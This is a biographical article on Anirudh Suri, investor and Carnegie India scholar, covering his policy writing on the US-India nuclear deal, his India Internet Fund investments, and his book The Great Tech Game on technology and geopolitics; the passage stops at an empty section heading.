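# Anirudh Suri: investor, Carnegie India scholar and author on technology and geopolitics

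## Education and early policy work

Anirudh Suri is the managing partner of India Internet Fund, a venture capital fund. He is also a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2022 HarperCollins published his book *The Great Tech Game*, about how technology shapes the fortunes of nations.

Suri is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that publishes research to influence public policy. This means he publishes through Carnegie while his main job is at the fund. He first wrote for Carnegie in 2006, the year he left college, about nuclear diplomacy. Most of the public information about his early career comes from short biographies by Suri himself or by institutions that employed or hosted him. They largely agree on the employers but rarely give dates.

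### Studies

The most reliable dates for Suri's degrees come from the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Overseer, HAA elected director candidates* (2023), published the year he stood for a seat on the board of Harvard's alumni association. It lists a BA from Haverford College in 2006, an MBA from the University of Pennsylvania in 2012 and a master's in public administration from Harvard in 2014. The MBA is from Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the master's from the Harvard Kennedy School.

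Two earlier accounts, siliconindia's *IIG Launches India-Focused Startup Accelerator* and Jio Institute's *Anirudh Suri*, call this a joint MBA-MPA. The two-year gap between the halves is long for a joint degree and remains unexplained. He may have finished the Harvard half late. He was already enrolled in July 2010, when India Empire's *Diaspora Body* introduced him as coming from both schools.

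He double-majored in economics and political science at Haverford, a small college in Pennsylvania, with a concentration in peace and conflict studies. Several biographies also list the London School of Economics. Everand's *Anirudh Suri* describes him as studying economics and politics at both places, but neither the *Harvard Gazette* nor Carnegie India's *Anirudh Suri* lists a London degree. The most likely explanation is that he spent part of his undergraduate course in London. He also studied Mandarin at the Beijing Foreign Studies University, at an unknown date. It is unclear how well he learnt it, since Carnegie India lists English as his only language.

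### Kashmir, 2003

In the summer after his first year at Haverford, Suri did his first policy research, on Kashmir, the Himalayan region that India and Pakistan both claim. A college centre that supports student work on peace-building and on social, political and economic development sponsored the trip, one of the ten-week internships described in the college's *Students Practice Peace-Building Throughout World*. The plan emphasised the nuclear side of the conflict, but most of what he brought back was about charities.

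According to Haverford College's *Expert Panel on India/Pakistan Conflict Includes Anirudh Suri '06*, Suri spent two weeks in Washington with researchers from the University of Illinois and three weeks at the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies, a New Delhi think tank. He spent the rest of the summer in Kashmir, meeting activists, journalists, lawyers, politicians and militants. That October he presented a paper at a South Asia conference in Wisconsin. He argued that the violence had left many people orphaned or psychologically ill, and that Kashmiris would not take help from a government they blamed for the violence. Non-governmental organisations could therefore provide orphanages, jobs and psychiatric care and so persuade Kashmiris that India cared about them, while the press kept watch on the government.

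His next work, a study of how Kashmir's NGOs had developed, weakened that argument. The New Delhi institute published it in 2004. *The Eerie NGO Phenomenon in Kashmir*, by the journalist Parvaiz Bukhari (2010), reports Suri's finding that the number of NGOs rose sharply in the mid-1990s and that the government or one of its agencies sponsored most of the new groups. Some seemed to exist mainly on paper. An NGO can win trust that the state has lost only if people believe it is independent of the state, and many of these groups were not independent.

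That summer's student internship, which lasted a few weeks, is also the closest thing to development work in his record. He visited orphanages and psychiatric hospitals to assess their needs, and he helped WISCOMP, a women's organisation in New Delhi, with its humanitarian efforts. None of his biographies lists a job with an aid agency or development organisation.

### The Carnegie fellowship and the nuclear deal

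In 2006 the Carnegie Endowment gave Suri a junior fellowship, a one-year research post for recent graduates, in its South Asia Program in Washington. He was to work with Ashley Tellis. According to the college's article *Anirudh Suri '06 Wins Carnegie Endowment Junior Fellowship*, Tellis had advised Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, and helped broker the US-India nuclear agreement. Suri's duties would include researching China and Pakistan, preparing material for reports to congressional committees, and helping to draft speeches and opinion articles. In his application essay, he argued that China need not be a threat if the United States managed it properly, and he told the college that Washington should not press Beijing over Taiwan. At the time he wanted to become an Indian diplomat.

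Under the nuclear deal, the United States would supply India with civilian nuclear technology. India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against their spread, so the deal reversed decades of US policy. In return, India would place its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, under safeguards, which are International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons.

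Suri published two articles on the US-India nuclear deal, ten weeks apart. In *Indian Questioning of US-India Nuclear Deal* (17 August 2006), he explained why a bill in India's favour had alarmed so many Indians. The House of Representatives had passed the bill on 26 July with additions. Congress would vote again on the final agreement, and the president would have to report regularly on India's conduct. Non-binding sections listed further American aims, including an end to Indian production of bomb material, Indian support against Iran's nuclear programme, and permanent safeguards.

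The permanence of the inspections was contentious, because the recognised nuclear-weapon states may withdraw facilities from inspection when they wish. A group of prominent Indian nuclear scientists wrote to members of parliament that the deal would permanently restrict their research. The Communist Party of India (Marxist), an ally of the governing Congress party, feared that the deal would make India's foreign policy less independent, and the opposition BJP feared that it would weaken India's nuclear deterrent.

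Suri found the scientists' letter vague about which clauses they opposed and what India would lose. In response, he cited analysts who pointed out that 8 of India's 22 reactors would stay outside inspection, enough for at least 30 to 40 bombs a year on top of a stockpile they put at over 100. He gave more weight to the government's own worries: the permanent safeguards, the termination of the agreement if India tested another device, and the ban on transfers of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology.

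Even so, he considered the chance of rejection extremely low. He thought the communists were unlikely to withdraw their support from the government over this issue, and that objections in parliament might even help Indian negotiators, who could cite them when asking Washington and the IAEA for better terms.

By the time of the second article, *North Korea's Test and Congressional Delay*, dated 24 October 2006, the Senate had gone into recess without taking up its version of the bill, and North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. Suri worried that senators would now see the deal as a matter of the spread of nuclear weapons, when its supporters wanted them to see it as a matter of friendship with India.

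Suri reported that Indian officials were distinguishing India from North Korea in two ways. First, North Korea's weapons program had benefited from clandestine trade and Pakistani help, while India claimed a clean record of not spreading the technology. Second, North Korea had signed the NPT, accepted permanent safeguards and then violated them, while India had never signed and so had broken no such promise when it tested in 1998. Suri added that India could also argue that the North Korean test made it more urgent to bring a nuclear India inside the system of controls, where it could be a partner.

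He also set out the critics' view that India should not receive so large a reward for behaving as any responsible nuclear power should. They also argued that if the deal went through, North Korea, and perhaps Iran, might conclude that a country that waits out the first years of sanctions will eventually be forgiven. India's two distinctions do little to answer this last objection, because a government deciding whether to test would look at what India eventually got and would hardly be deterred by the fact that India had never signed the treaty. Suri did not really rebut the point. He advised India to persuade these critics and not to take comfort from the Bush administration's assurances that the two countries were different. He thought the timing was lucky because India had about a month to make its case before Congress returned.

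Suri was cautious about the bill's prospects in Congress. He thought its best chance was the "lame duck" session in November, when outgoing members still vote after an election. If the Senate did not pass it then, the bill would have to start again in committee, quite possibly under a Democratic majority, and the Democrats had wanted to introduce 19 amendments in the previous session. Suri expected that even a successful bill might carry conditions India could not accept, particularly limits on exports and re-exports and American monitoring of how India used what it bought. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had promised parliament's opposition parties and the scientists that the final text would keep to the terms of July 2005 and March 2006, so too many conditions could force him to walk away. American companies had a strong interest in the deal succeeding, as some estimates put the business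 at stake for them at $80–100 billion.

Suri thought it would be a mistake to walk away from the imperfect nuclear agreement with the United States, mainly because it could open nuclear trade between India and other countries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that jointly set rules for nuclear exports, barred its members from most nuclear trade with India. If the American deal led the group to change its rules, France and Russia could sell India their latest technology and South Africa could sell it fuel, probably on easier terms than Washington's.

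The strategic-affairs writer Brahma Chellaney records in *India's increasingly combustible neighborhood* that the deal was completed in October 2008. That same year the suppliers' group allowed India to trade with other countries, under American pressure according to the foreign-policy blog rajesh622. Suri's case for accepting an imperfect text holds up well given that outcome. His August forecast was only partly right. The deal survived, but the communists and their allies withdrew their support for the government over it in July 2008, and the government had to win a confidence vote to stay in office. Both articles are clear about procedure and fair to opponents but lean towards the deal, which is unsurprising given that Suri was a junior researcher whose supervisor had helped to broker it.

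### Consulting, banking and government

Haverford College expected him to divide his first year of work between the Carnegie fellowship and the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, where he would be an assistant. He explained the consulting work to the college with two hypothetical clients, General Electric losing money in some regions and New Jersey running a budget deficit. There is no record of how long he stayed at McKinsey. Jio Institute says his clients there and at the investment bank Goldman Sachs were in consumer goods, retail, healthcare, energy and the public sector, but it does not specify which fields he worked in at each firm.

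Accounts differ on where he did the consulting. Carnegie India places it in New York, as do Everand and Metacast's *The Great Tech Game with Author and Investor Anirudh Suri* (2022). According to a 2023 campaign notice for an alumni election, posted on the Harvard Club of France's website, he spent much of his time at McKinsey in London. Both may be true, since consultants often belong to one office and serve clients in another city. The notice focused on his ties to Britain, which would be a reason to emphasize his time in London.

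Every account that names a city places Suri's job at Goldman Sachs in London. According to the same notice, he took the job after studying at the London School of Economics and had become a "Goldman Sachs Global Leader" in 2004, while still an undergraduate. That title was an honour from the bank's foundation, not a post. If the job came directly after his London studies, it was probably a student placement, though no biography describes it as one.

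Even less is known about Suri's time in Beijing. Carnegie India lists the China Institute of International Studies, the Chinese foreign ministry's think tank, among his former employers, and India's World's *Anirudh Suri* refers to "think tanks in Washington and Beijing". Neither gives a date, a job title or a publication, and the biographies on Everand and Metacast omit the institute. His stay was probably short. He entered Haverford only in 2002 and, shortly after moving back to India, said he had spent ten or eleven years studying and working in the United States, which leaves little time for a long stay in either London or Beijing.

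His work for the Indian government is slightly better documented. siliconindia says he advised the Minister of State for Communications and Technology, a junior minister, on policy for mobile telephony, broadband internet and cybersecurity. India Empire interviewed him in July 2010 about GYIPS, a network he had founded of young Indian professionals around the world, and mentioned that he was then working on a project with the information technology ministry in New Delhi. If that project was the advisory post, as seems likely, he did the work while still a graduate student, perhaps over a summer.

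No account names the minister, gives the length of the post or identifies a policy he helped to write. His profile on the startup website Wellfound, *Anirudh Suri*, lists the post only as "policy advisor in the Indian Government". He did work on telecommunications and cybersecurity inside a ministry more than a decade before his book appeared, but it is impossible to judge how much influence he had there.

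In *Anirudh Suri '06*, an interview for his old college, Haverford, Suri said he had planned to return to a corporate job in consulting or private equity after graduate school, but started a fund and a technology company instead. He had not gone to graduate school to prepare for government. He hoped to work in the public sector and take part in what he called the "equitable development of India" late in his career.

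## Founding and running India Internet Fund

Suri went into business for himself because he saw huge room for growth in India's internet and mobile sector, which he called "nascent" in an interview for Haverford College. He also wanted to use an entrepreneurial streak that he said he had always had. He compared a founder to an emperor with no clothes, and said that running a startup had shown him his own weaknesses. He already considered the decision a good one for that reason, although he could not yet tell whether his fund or his technology startup would succeed.

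He seems to have begun before he finished his studies. The fund launched in December 2011, and his MBA dates from 2012.

### The launch in 2011

The firm started as an accelerator called the India Internet Group. Accelerators give new startups small sums of money, advice and office space, usually in return for shares. The group launched with a business-plan competition for entrepreneurs living, working or studying in the United States who wanted to build an internet or mobile company in India. Winners would receive up to $150,000, office space, legal advice and introductions to mentors. According to siliconindia, the group planned to look for entrants at leading business, engineering and design schools and at consultancies and technology companies. Suri, a Wharton student who had worked at McKinsey, fitted that description. It is unclear who won or whether the competition led to any companies.

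The group also invested outside the competition, putting $25,000 to $100,000 into some startups and as much as $300,000 to $500,000 into others, depending on their stage and needs. It had offices in Mumbai and New York. The group and its partners had already backed three companies led by entrepreneurs from the United States: Exclusively.in, Ignighter and The Wild East Group.

Accounts of who founded the fund differ. siliconindia names two co-founders, Suri and Nihal Mehta, an American marketing-technology entrepreneur who was then running LocalResponse. FinSMEs' *India Internet Group Launches* (2011) names only Suri, as founding partner and leader, with advisers including Rajan Anandan, then head of Google India. The accounts are compatible if Mehta helped found the group while Suri ran it, which is likely because Mehta had another company to manage.

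*India Internet Fund*, an entry in Unicorn Nest's investor database, lists a third name, James Pallotta. The entry is a weak source because it gives the average age of the fund's startups at investment as 11 years, which is implausible for a fund that backs new companies, and elsewhere as four to five years.

In his own profiles Suri calls the business an early-stage fund and does not mention an accelerator. By 2017 it was India Internet Fund.

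### How the fund invests

The fullest account of the fund comes from an interview that Suri gave in December 2017 to Sramana Mitra, who runs an online accelerator for entrepreneurs. Mitra (2018) published the transcript in four parts in *1Mby1M Virtual Accelerator Investor Forum*. Suri described a fund that makes seed investments, the first outside money a startup takes, usually after friends and family have invested and before larger funds do. The larger funds invest in later rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on. In each round the company sells new shares, which leaves earlier investors with a smaller fraction of it. A seed fund makes its money at what investors call an exit, when it sells its shares because another company buys the startup or a later investor buys the fund out.

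Every company Suri backs needs an "Indian angle", but this is a loose condition. An Indian company selling to Americans qualifies, as does an American company selling to Indians.

Suri said the fund had about $65 million across the United States and India, and had made 15 investments in India. Its first cheque to a company was usually between $50,000 and about $500,000, so 15 first cheques at the top of that range would total $7.5 million. The fund sometimes invested again as a company grew, which would account for part of the difference. But investing all $65 million in those 15 companies would have meant an average of $4.3 million each, more than eight times the top of its usual range for a first cheque.

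Later in the interview, Suri said five or six of the companies were in the United States and a couple in Hong Kong and Sri Lanka, which suggests that the 15 companies were the whole portfolio and not just the Indian part. If so, a separate set of American companies cannot explain where the rest of the money went. The $65 million might include money that investors had promised but the fund had not yet spent, or a rise in the value of the shares it held. Suri did not explain the figure, and Mitra did not ask him to. Suri also did not say who had invested in the fund or what they had earned.

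Suri told Mitra that exits are hard to achieve in India because companies there take longer to build. She suggested that early investors often hold a company for five to seven years and then sell to the larger funds that invest at Series B or C, and he agreed that this was a trend.

Those larger funds are also a threat to the early ones. They often insist on a liquidation preference, which gives them their money back before other shareholders receive anything. If a company raises $50 million on such terms and then sells for $40 million, the seed investor can get nothing, even though the company sold for many times its starting value. When Mitra asked how Suri protected the fund against this, Suri said he had no real solution. He tried to negotiate some protection, but the investor who brings the most money has the most leverage, so he relied mainly on good relationships with founders and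 later investors.

Mitra also asked about small exits, where a startup raises little money and sells for $10 million to $15 million. Suri often advised founders that $10 million was not a bad exit, and he saw Indian companies becoming more interested in purchases of that size. For a fund, though, he thought the arithmetic was difficult, because many of its companies will fail and the successes would return only five to ten times the money. If a fund puts $500,000 into each of ten companies, eight fail and the other two return five times the investment, the fund gets back only the $5 million it spent, perhaps after a decade. A single company that returned a hundred times the investment would bring in $50 million. Seed funds therefore need an occasional very large success, and a fund and a founder can reasonably disagree about whether to accept an offer.

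Suri criticized investors who expected every company to be such a success. He thought food-delivery and other local delivery startups had expanded without checking whether they made money on each order, partly because founders who wanted to grow slowly saw competitors raising $50 million and lost their nerve.

He also thought the easy ideas had run out. For five to seven years, Indian founders had done well by copying business models from the United States and later China. By 2017 most of those models had Indian versions, and new founders had to start from a specific local problem. He doubted the common view that cheap labour gave Indian startups an advantage, because many workers lacked the necessary skills. This skills gap made education technology attractive to him, but the fund had not yet invested in the sector.

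### Tala

Suri discussed Tala first and at greatest length. Shivani Siroya, a former investment-bank analyst, started the Los Angeles-based lender in 2011 as InVenture to address a gap in lending to the poor. Small traders in India, such as tailors and flower sellers, dealt mostly in cash, so they had no records to show a lender. According to *Shivani Siroya* (2013), a profile by Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, lenders responded with small, high-interest loans with short repayment periods, even for people who could afford to repay. Many borrowers then took out one loan to pay off another.

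Suri told Mitra that the company filled this gap with data from people's mobile phones, such as how often they topped up their credit and whether they paid their phone bills on time. But early on, in 2013, its main source of data was a bookkeeping service called InSight. Traders sent one text message a day listing their income and spending in a simple code, so "2000 1000F 50T" meant 2,000 rupees earned, 1,000 spent on food and 50 on travel. After 30 days, an algorithm used these figures to estimate how likely a trader was to repay a loan. Additional checks included phone top-ups, rent and school fees. Local women earned small payments for recruiting users and keeping them active, and the company audited a random 5% of its sample each month. The service then had three paying lenders and just over 4,000 users in three Indian states.

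Suri said he invested first because of Siroya and her team, and second because the problem was important. He said the fund was one of the company's first few investors, alongside Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The date is uncertain. TeaserClub's *India Internet Fund*, another database entry, dates the investment to 2015, four years after the company started, which would be late for one of its first backers.

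InVenture originally sold its scores to microfinance and affordable-housing lenders in India but, as Suri explained to Mitra, soon realised that this would never be very profitable. So it began to lend its own money, and expanded to Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere. Fortune (2019) reported that by 2019 the company had lent $1 billion to about 4 million customers in five countries, with a repayment rate of about 92%. A typical loan ran for 30 days at 5% to 15%.

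Those are high rates for a single month. Defaults explain some of this. If the other 8% of the money was never repaid, the company would have had to charge nearly 9% per loan to recover what it had lent. But Siroya had originally aimed to get poor borrowers longer loans at lower interest, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-day loan at 15%.

Tala has continued to grow, raising $145 million in 2021 and taking its total funding above $350 million, according to FF News' *Tala Raises $145 Million Series E to Become Largest Financial Platform*. In February 2026 the company reported more than 13 million customers and $7 billion lent, according to Citizen Digital's *Forbes names Tala among world's 50 hottest fintechs in 2026 ranking* (2026). That June it cut jobs worldwide while centralising its operations, though Abuya (2026), in *Tala job cuts hit Kenya as lender centralises global operations*,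 put the share of Kenyan staff affected at under 10%. In November it announced loans in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar, through two Latin American payment apps. Its credit assessment now uses artificial intelligence along with data on customers' behaviour, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Tala is good evidence that Suri could spot a promising founder early. It is weaker evidence of how well the fund has done, because he has not disclosed how much he invested, what share the fund got or whether it has sold that share. Each later round would also have reduced the share unless the fund invested more.

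Suri concluded from Tala and another of his companies, Tookitaki, that successful startups tended to be those that changed course to find a better market. Tookitaki began by combining data from Facebook and Google to target online advertisements, and later applied the same tools to data analysis for banks and insurers. Suri's conclusion may be true, but two successes cannot establish it because failing companies also change course.

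### EkSMS and Findable

Suri also founded two startups, both meant to help local shops and restaurants reach customers by phone. The first, EkSMS, preceded the fund's public launch, and siliconindia described it as India's first personalised recommendation engine to work by text message and on the web. His Wellfound profile describes a service through which local merchants could advertise and manage their stock in real time, and mentions recommendations for restaurants, bars and cafes.

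Findable let shoppers search for a product and see which nearby stores had it. Suri was its founder and chief executive, through a company called Inter Mobile Ventures. According to TeaserClub, Findable covered shops in Delhi, Mumbai and Bangalore and later added payment and home delivery. TeaserClub also lists it among India Internet Fund's investments, with a round in 2014. If that is correct, the fund Suri managed invested in a company he had founded. This is not unusual for a firm that said at its launch that it would build startups as well as invest in them, but it makes the investment a poor test of his judgement of other people's companies.

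Both startups have probably closed. Jio Institute's undated biography of him mentions them, but Carnegie India's does not, and neither startup shows signs of recent activity. He did not mention Findable in the 2017 interview, even when criticising local delivery companies.

### AI investments and recent activity

Several of the fund's companies used machine learning well before the current wave of AI. Besides Tala and Tookitaki, TeaserClub lists a 2014 investment in Frrole, which analysed social media posts to tell companies about their customers, and a 2020 investment in Alavi.ai, a tool that helps small retailers target their marketing. All four applied AI to data about people, mostly to predict what they would buy or whether they would repay a loan, and none developed large AI models.

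The only deal TeaserClub lists after 2021 is a 2024 seed investment in Humantic AI, a Californian company whose software predicts the personalities of potential customers for sales teams. In *Funding, goals and the future*, Humantic AI's founder explains that the company grew out of Frrole and that some of Frrole's investors received shares in it while others sold out. The post names several backers of the company's $1.5 million first round, but not India Internet Fund, so the fund may have carried over its old stake in Frrole rather than made a new investment. TeaserClub's dates are also unreliable, since it lists an investment in the music service Saavn in 2009, two years before the fund's launch.

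Carnegie India's current biography lists Suri as the fund's managing partner, so the fund appears to still exist, but there is no firm evidence that it made a new investment between 2024 and 2026. It may now mainly manage investments it made years ago, which would be normal for a venture fund of its age.

Even less is known about his other fund, the Zanskar Climate Fund. In 2023 the campaign notice on the Harvard Club of France's website named him as managing partner of both this fund and India Internet Fund, and described them as technology-focused venture funds based in India and the United States. He said in the notice that climate change was close to his "day to day work". The climate fund's size, investors and holdings are not public. Carnegie India's biography of him lists climate technology among his interests but doesn't mention the fund. He may have closed it, or never finished raising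 money for it.

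## How he came to write The Great Tech Game

By the time the 556-page *The Great Tech Game* came out on 21 February 2022, Suri had been investing in startups for about ten years. He had written his articles on nuclear diplomacy long before.

### His reasons

In *HarperCollins Publishers India is proud to announce 'The Great Tech Game'* (2022), issued a month before publication, Suri said he wrote the book because "a broad macro view of how technology is transforming our world is absent". He recalled that when he was growing up, history, trade and geopolitics influenced daily life but few people paid attention, and he thought most people now missed the scale of technology's influence in the same way. He had tried to piece together the larger story with help from strategic thinkers around the world, and he hoped to start a conversation about how to adapt. In the book, as quoted in 5 Dariya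 News' *India must become a tech nation, not just a talent nation*, he admits that he "cannot claim to have all the answers", but he feels strongly that the conversation is urgent.

He spoke more about his own life in interviews that year. On The Indianaut Podcast's *'The Great Tech Game' Author Anirudh Suri*, he talked about his path from school to the fund before turning to the book. He also spoke for nearly an hour on the podcast Network Capital, in an episode titled *The Great Tech Game* that Metacast dates to 13 May. Network Capital billed him as the first author to launch NFTs (digital tokens that record who owns an item) for his book.

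In a May 2022 review of the book, *Promises and Perils of Digital Transformation*, Khan (2022) wrote that Suri's background in finance seemed to have motivated him to write it. According to a biography for that year's Bangalore Literature Festival, his work at McKinsey, at Goldman Sachs and for the government let him see technology's potential from different vantage points.

Finance is probably only part of the explanation. His 2006 articles were about a country that needed nuclear technology from others and had to accept their conditions to get it, and the book raises much the same problem for digital technology. Investing would have brought him to the problem from another direction, since a venture capitalist is well placed to notice connections between investment and geopolitics. To illustrate the book's subject, 5 Dariya News asks whether the billions of dollars that went into the Indian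 telecoms company Reliance Jio at the height of the Covid crisis had anything to do with the trade and technology wars between the United States and China.

Suri also had a financial interest in the policies he recommends. He argues that India should adopt policies that help technology grow, and these would benefit the fund he ran, which invested in Indian technology companies. He was open about running the fund, and his advice may still be right.

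### The argument

The book's title adapts the "Great Game", the nineteenth-century rivalry between Britain and Russia over Central Asia. Suri applies the phrase to a series of contests going back to the beginnings of farming. The Carnegie Endowment's *Book Talk* (2022), a summary of a public discussion of the book, lists four.

In the agricultural game, societies competed to produce a surplus, which allowed them to become more complex. In the trading game, power went to those who controlled the choke points of growing world trade. The industrial and colonial game made the western European powers dominant. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, says the agricultural game began in about 10,000 BC and the industrial and colonial game in 1500 AD, and adds that India missed the latter and was among its victims. The fourth game, over technology, is being played now. Suri argues that each game influenced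 the next, so countries can learn from the earlier ones.

According to *The Great Tech Game*, a review by the researcher Yash Gupte for the Pune International Centre, Suri argues that Britain gained geopolitical leverage from its dominance of undersea telegraph cables. As in the trading game, whoever owns a route that everyone needs has power over the people who use it. The book also covers today's undersea fibre-optic cables.

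The telegraph and the steam engine were both technologies, so technology can hardly be a new force that arrived after industry, as the sequence implies. The argument works better as a claim about particular technologies. Suri seems to mean this, since Gupte lists the modern sources of power as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors.

Suri says a country needs talent, capital, technology, strategy and policy to win. He thinks each country has to work out where it has an advantage over others and build its own strategy on that. It also needs partners, because no country can master every technology.

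Governments do not control all five. Companies own much of the technology and employ much of the talent, and HarperCollins India calls dividing roles between states and companies a particularly challenging part of the race. A government wants its technology companies to be strong enough to compete abroad but willing to obey it at home. According to readers' summaries on the Goodreads page for *The Great Tech Game*, one of the book's five parts covers this struggle, including India's dispute with WhatsApp.

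Singh (2025), in a review also titled *The Great Tech Game*, reports that Suri sorts countries by their influence over technology. "Players" such as the United States and China drive innovation and set norms, while "rule-makers" such as the European Union have the power to regulate. "Rule-takers" use technology without influencing how it develops, and "subjects" are dependent and have no say. The European example matters for India because it suggests that a large market can gain influence through regulation even where others lead in innovation.

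### Digital colonialism

Digital colonialism is the dependence of technology-poor countries on technology-rich ones, likened to colonial rule. Gupte's review treats it as the extreme case, with countries that stay passive risking "digital dependency or even digital colonialism".

Ordinary trade dependence is milder than dependence on foreign digital platforms. A country that imports all its tractors depends on the manufacturer, but once the tractors arrive, farmers can use them as they like, and next year the country can buy from someone else. If its people talk, shop and pay through foreign platforms, the dependence continues every day. The platforms' owners set the terms, collect the data and keep much of the profit, and users find it hard to leave a service that everyone they know uses. Suri calls data the oil of the digital age, which makes the colonial comparison closer, since colonies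 also supplied raw materials that others turned into more valuable products.

Suri did not invent the idea of digital colonialism, and other writers use it more harshly. In *Digital colonialism: The evolution of US empire*, Kwet blames American technology corporations for gaining too much power over business, labour, social media and entertainment in poorer countries. The communication researcher Toussaint Nothias, quoted in NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, sees a colonial pattern in how technology leaders talk about doing good and in products that extract value and deepen inequality. Suri worries about Chinese companies as well as Western ones, and he wants countries like India to build their own technology. That would probably not satisfy Kwet, because large Indian companies could hold the same kind of power.

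The comparison has limits. Colonial powers ruled by force, and a colony could not reprimand its ruler as India did WhatsApp. The term fits a small country with little bargaining power better than it fits India, which has hundreds of millions of customers that foreign companies want.

Suri considers whether digital colonialism is inevitable, and weighs two possible futures. In one, countries cooperate under standards they all accept. A technology-poor country could then switch suppliers more easily, although a lot would still depend on who wrote the standards. In the other, a "digital Berlin Wall" goes up and countries increasingly nationalise their technology. Poorer countries would then face pressure to choose a side. Singh reports that Suri urges them to refuse. Suri calls his alternative "Digital Non-Alignment", after the Cold War policy of joining neither bloc. Africa, Latin America and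 Southeast Asia would work together and reject a choice between Washington and Beijing.

His own advice could make the wall more likely. He wants India to develop its own semiconductors, AI, cybersecurity and cloud infrastructure and to take control of its data. If every country did this, the result would look a lot like nationalisation. He also insists on partnerships, which eases the problem, but governments would still have to choose which technologies to rely on others for, and each would want to choose only a few.

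He calls the hopeful outcome "Pax Technologica", which Gupte explains as an era of peace and prosperity driven by technology. On The Indianaut Podcast, the same phrase describes the present, as the latest in a line of eras that includes Pax Romana, Pax Britannica and Pax Americana. The term is an awkward fit in either sense, because Rome, Britain and the United States were powers that could impose some order, while technology is something rival powers are fighting over.

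### What he says about India

Suri applied his five requirements to India in the StratNews Global interview *India Must Be Early In Tech Innovation Waves Like BioTech, ClimateTech*. He said the country had plenty of talent and capital but lacked technology, policy and strategy.

He was unimpressed by the number of Indian unicorns, private startups valued at $1 billion or more. There were then about a hundred, and he said their combined bank balances would not match that of even one big American technology company. Cash is a sensible comparison because a startup's valuation reflects what investors paid for a slice of its shares, and the company cannot spend that valuation on research.

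He wanted India to enter new fields such as biotechnology and climate technology early rather than keep trying to catch up. This fits what he told Mitra in 2017, that Indian founders were running out of foreign business models to copy.

His confidence in Indian talent can be consistent with the skills gap he described in the same interview, because a country can have many excellent engineers and a much larger number of poorly trained workers. The book's programme for India includes education, retraining, more research and incentives for innovators to stay in the country. He also wants India to keep expanding Aadhaar, its national identity system, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), its system for instant payments between bank accounts. These systems are technological achievements, so by "lacks technology" he presumably meant the advanced technologies, such as chips, that India still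 buys from others.

### Reception

The earliest praise came from the publisher, HarperCollins India, whose announcement carried endorsements from the psychologist Adam Grant, the Infosys co-founder S. D. Shibulal, the government's principal scientific adviser K. VijayRaghavan and others. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, called the book "jargon-free and accessible". ThePrint's *New book provides insight on how nations need digital fair play* reprinted several of these endorsements as "peer reviews", but publishers collect such comments to advertise books and have no reason to print unfavourable ones.

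Carnegie India held its discussion of the book at the India International Centre in New Delhi on 18 April 2022. The setting was friendly, since Carnegie India lists the book as the work of one of its scholars, and one speaker, Rajan Anandan, had advised Suri's fund when it launched. The other speakers were Mohan Kumar and Jahnavi Phalkey, and Rudra Chaudhuri moderated. The panellists largely built on Suri's argument, giving examples of technology affecting conflicts, including a cyberattack on northern India during the 2020 military standoff with China in Ladakh. They also agreed that India put too little effort into research and had poor digital infrastructure in rural areas.

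India has promoted its public digital systems, known together as India Stack, as a model for other countries. The panellists' most useful suggestion was that India should concentrate on building specific applications that could sell abroad. A foreign government may admire a system like Aadhaar but still prefer to build its own, whereas a good application can win customers without government adoption.

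The independent reviews were favorable, with some reservations. The Tribune, in a short review, described the book as five booklets combined into one coherent narrative and asked whether talent alone could make India a winner. Suri's answer in the StratNews Global interview is clearly no, so he and the newspaper agree on this point.

Khan found the book a good overview of the new form of capitalism, perhaps intended for people in finance with wider interests, but one that did not go far into the surrounding debates. Suri's statement that he did not have all the answers and wanted to start a conversation is only a partial defence, because starting a conversation also calls for setting out the main disagreements. For instance, readers deciding whether to accept the contested idea of digital colonialism need to know why some people don't.

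Singh admired the book and gave it five stars, but thought technically trained readers might want more on how blockchain, Web3 and generative AI work. The complaint about generative AI is a little unfair, since the book came out nine months before ChatGPT. Singh also suggested that Suri might be too optimistic about state-led strategies, given how complicated democratic policymaking is and how hard established businesses can resist. This criticism is more serious, because three of Suri's five requirements depend heavily on government, and he says India is short of those three. A list of what a government should do does not explain why earlier governments failed to do it or why the next one would be different. Suri's chapters on governments and technology companies address part of this problem, the resistance from business.

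Singh's review calls for some caution because it says Suri worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that his other biographies don't mention. Singh may have confused it with the Carnegie Endowment.

The book has 131 ratings on Goodreads, 90% of them four or five stars. This is weak evidence of quality, because many of the written reviews date from March 2022, within weeks of publication, and several closely follow the publisher's description. Two reviews contain the same sentence with the same misspelling.

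### The podcast

Suri continued the discussion at public events and on a podcast. In July 2022 he gave a talk in Bangalore on what India should do to win the "great tech game", advertised in Explocity's *A Game Plan for India in the Great Tech Game* (2022). In 2023 he joined a Jaipur Literature Festival session on technology and morality, recorded as Jaipur Bytes' *The Great Game of Tech Morality*. He also named an interview series after the book. *The Great Tech Game Podcast* was running by March 2024 and reached its 54th episode in May 2026. Recent episodes include a separate series on AI called AI Futures.

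The podcast covers business, current affairs and geopolitics, and is aimed partly at listeners who want to get ahead in their careers. In episode 23, listed under the show's earlier title, *The Great Tech Game, with Anirudh Suri*, Suri asked the investor and columnist Ruchir Sharma whether India would be the "breakout nation" of the decade.

Some guests disagree with the book. In episode 54 Suri interviewed Kanwal Rekhi, a venture capitalist who in 1987 became the first Indian-American founder to list a venture-backed company on an American stock exchange. Suri had argued that India should give its innovators reasons to stay. Rekhi questioned the usual worry about "brain drain", and the two discussed whether Indians who left for the United States had instead built a "brain trust" that India could draw on. They also discussed whether Indian regulation was holding back the 10 million entrepreneurs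 Rekhi thinks the country needs by 2047.

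## Carnegie India and his work on AI

Suri was a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India by the middle of 2023, when he hosted an episode about climate finance on the centre's podcast, Interpreting India. The episode notes describe him by that title. He had probably started earlier, because Carnegie India published an article by him that March, but no source gives a start date.

### From climate finance to AI

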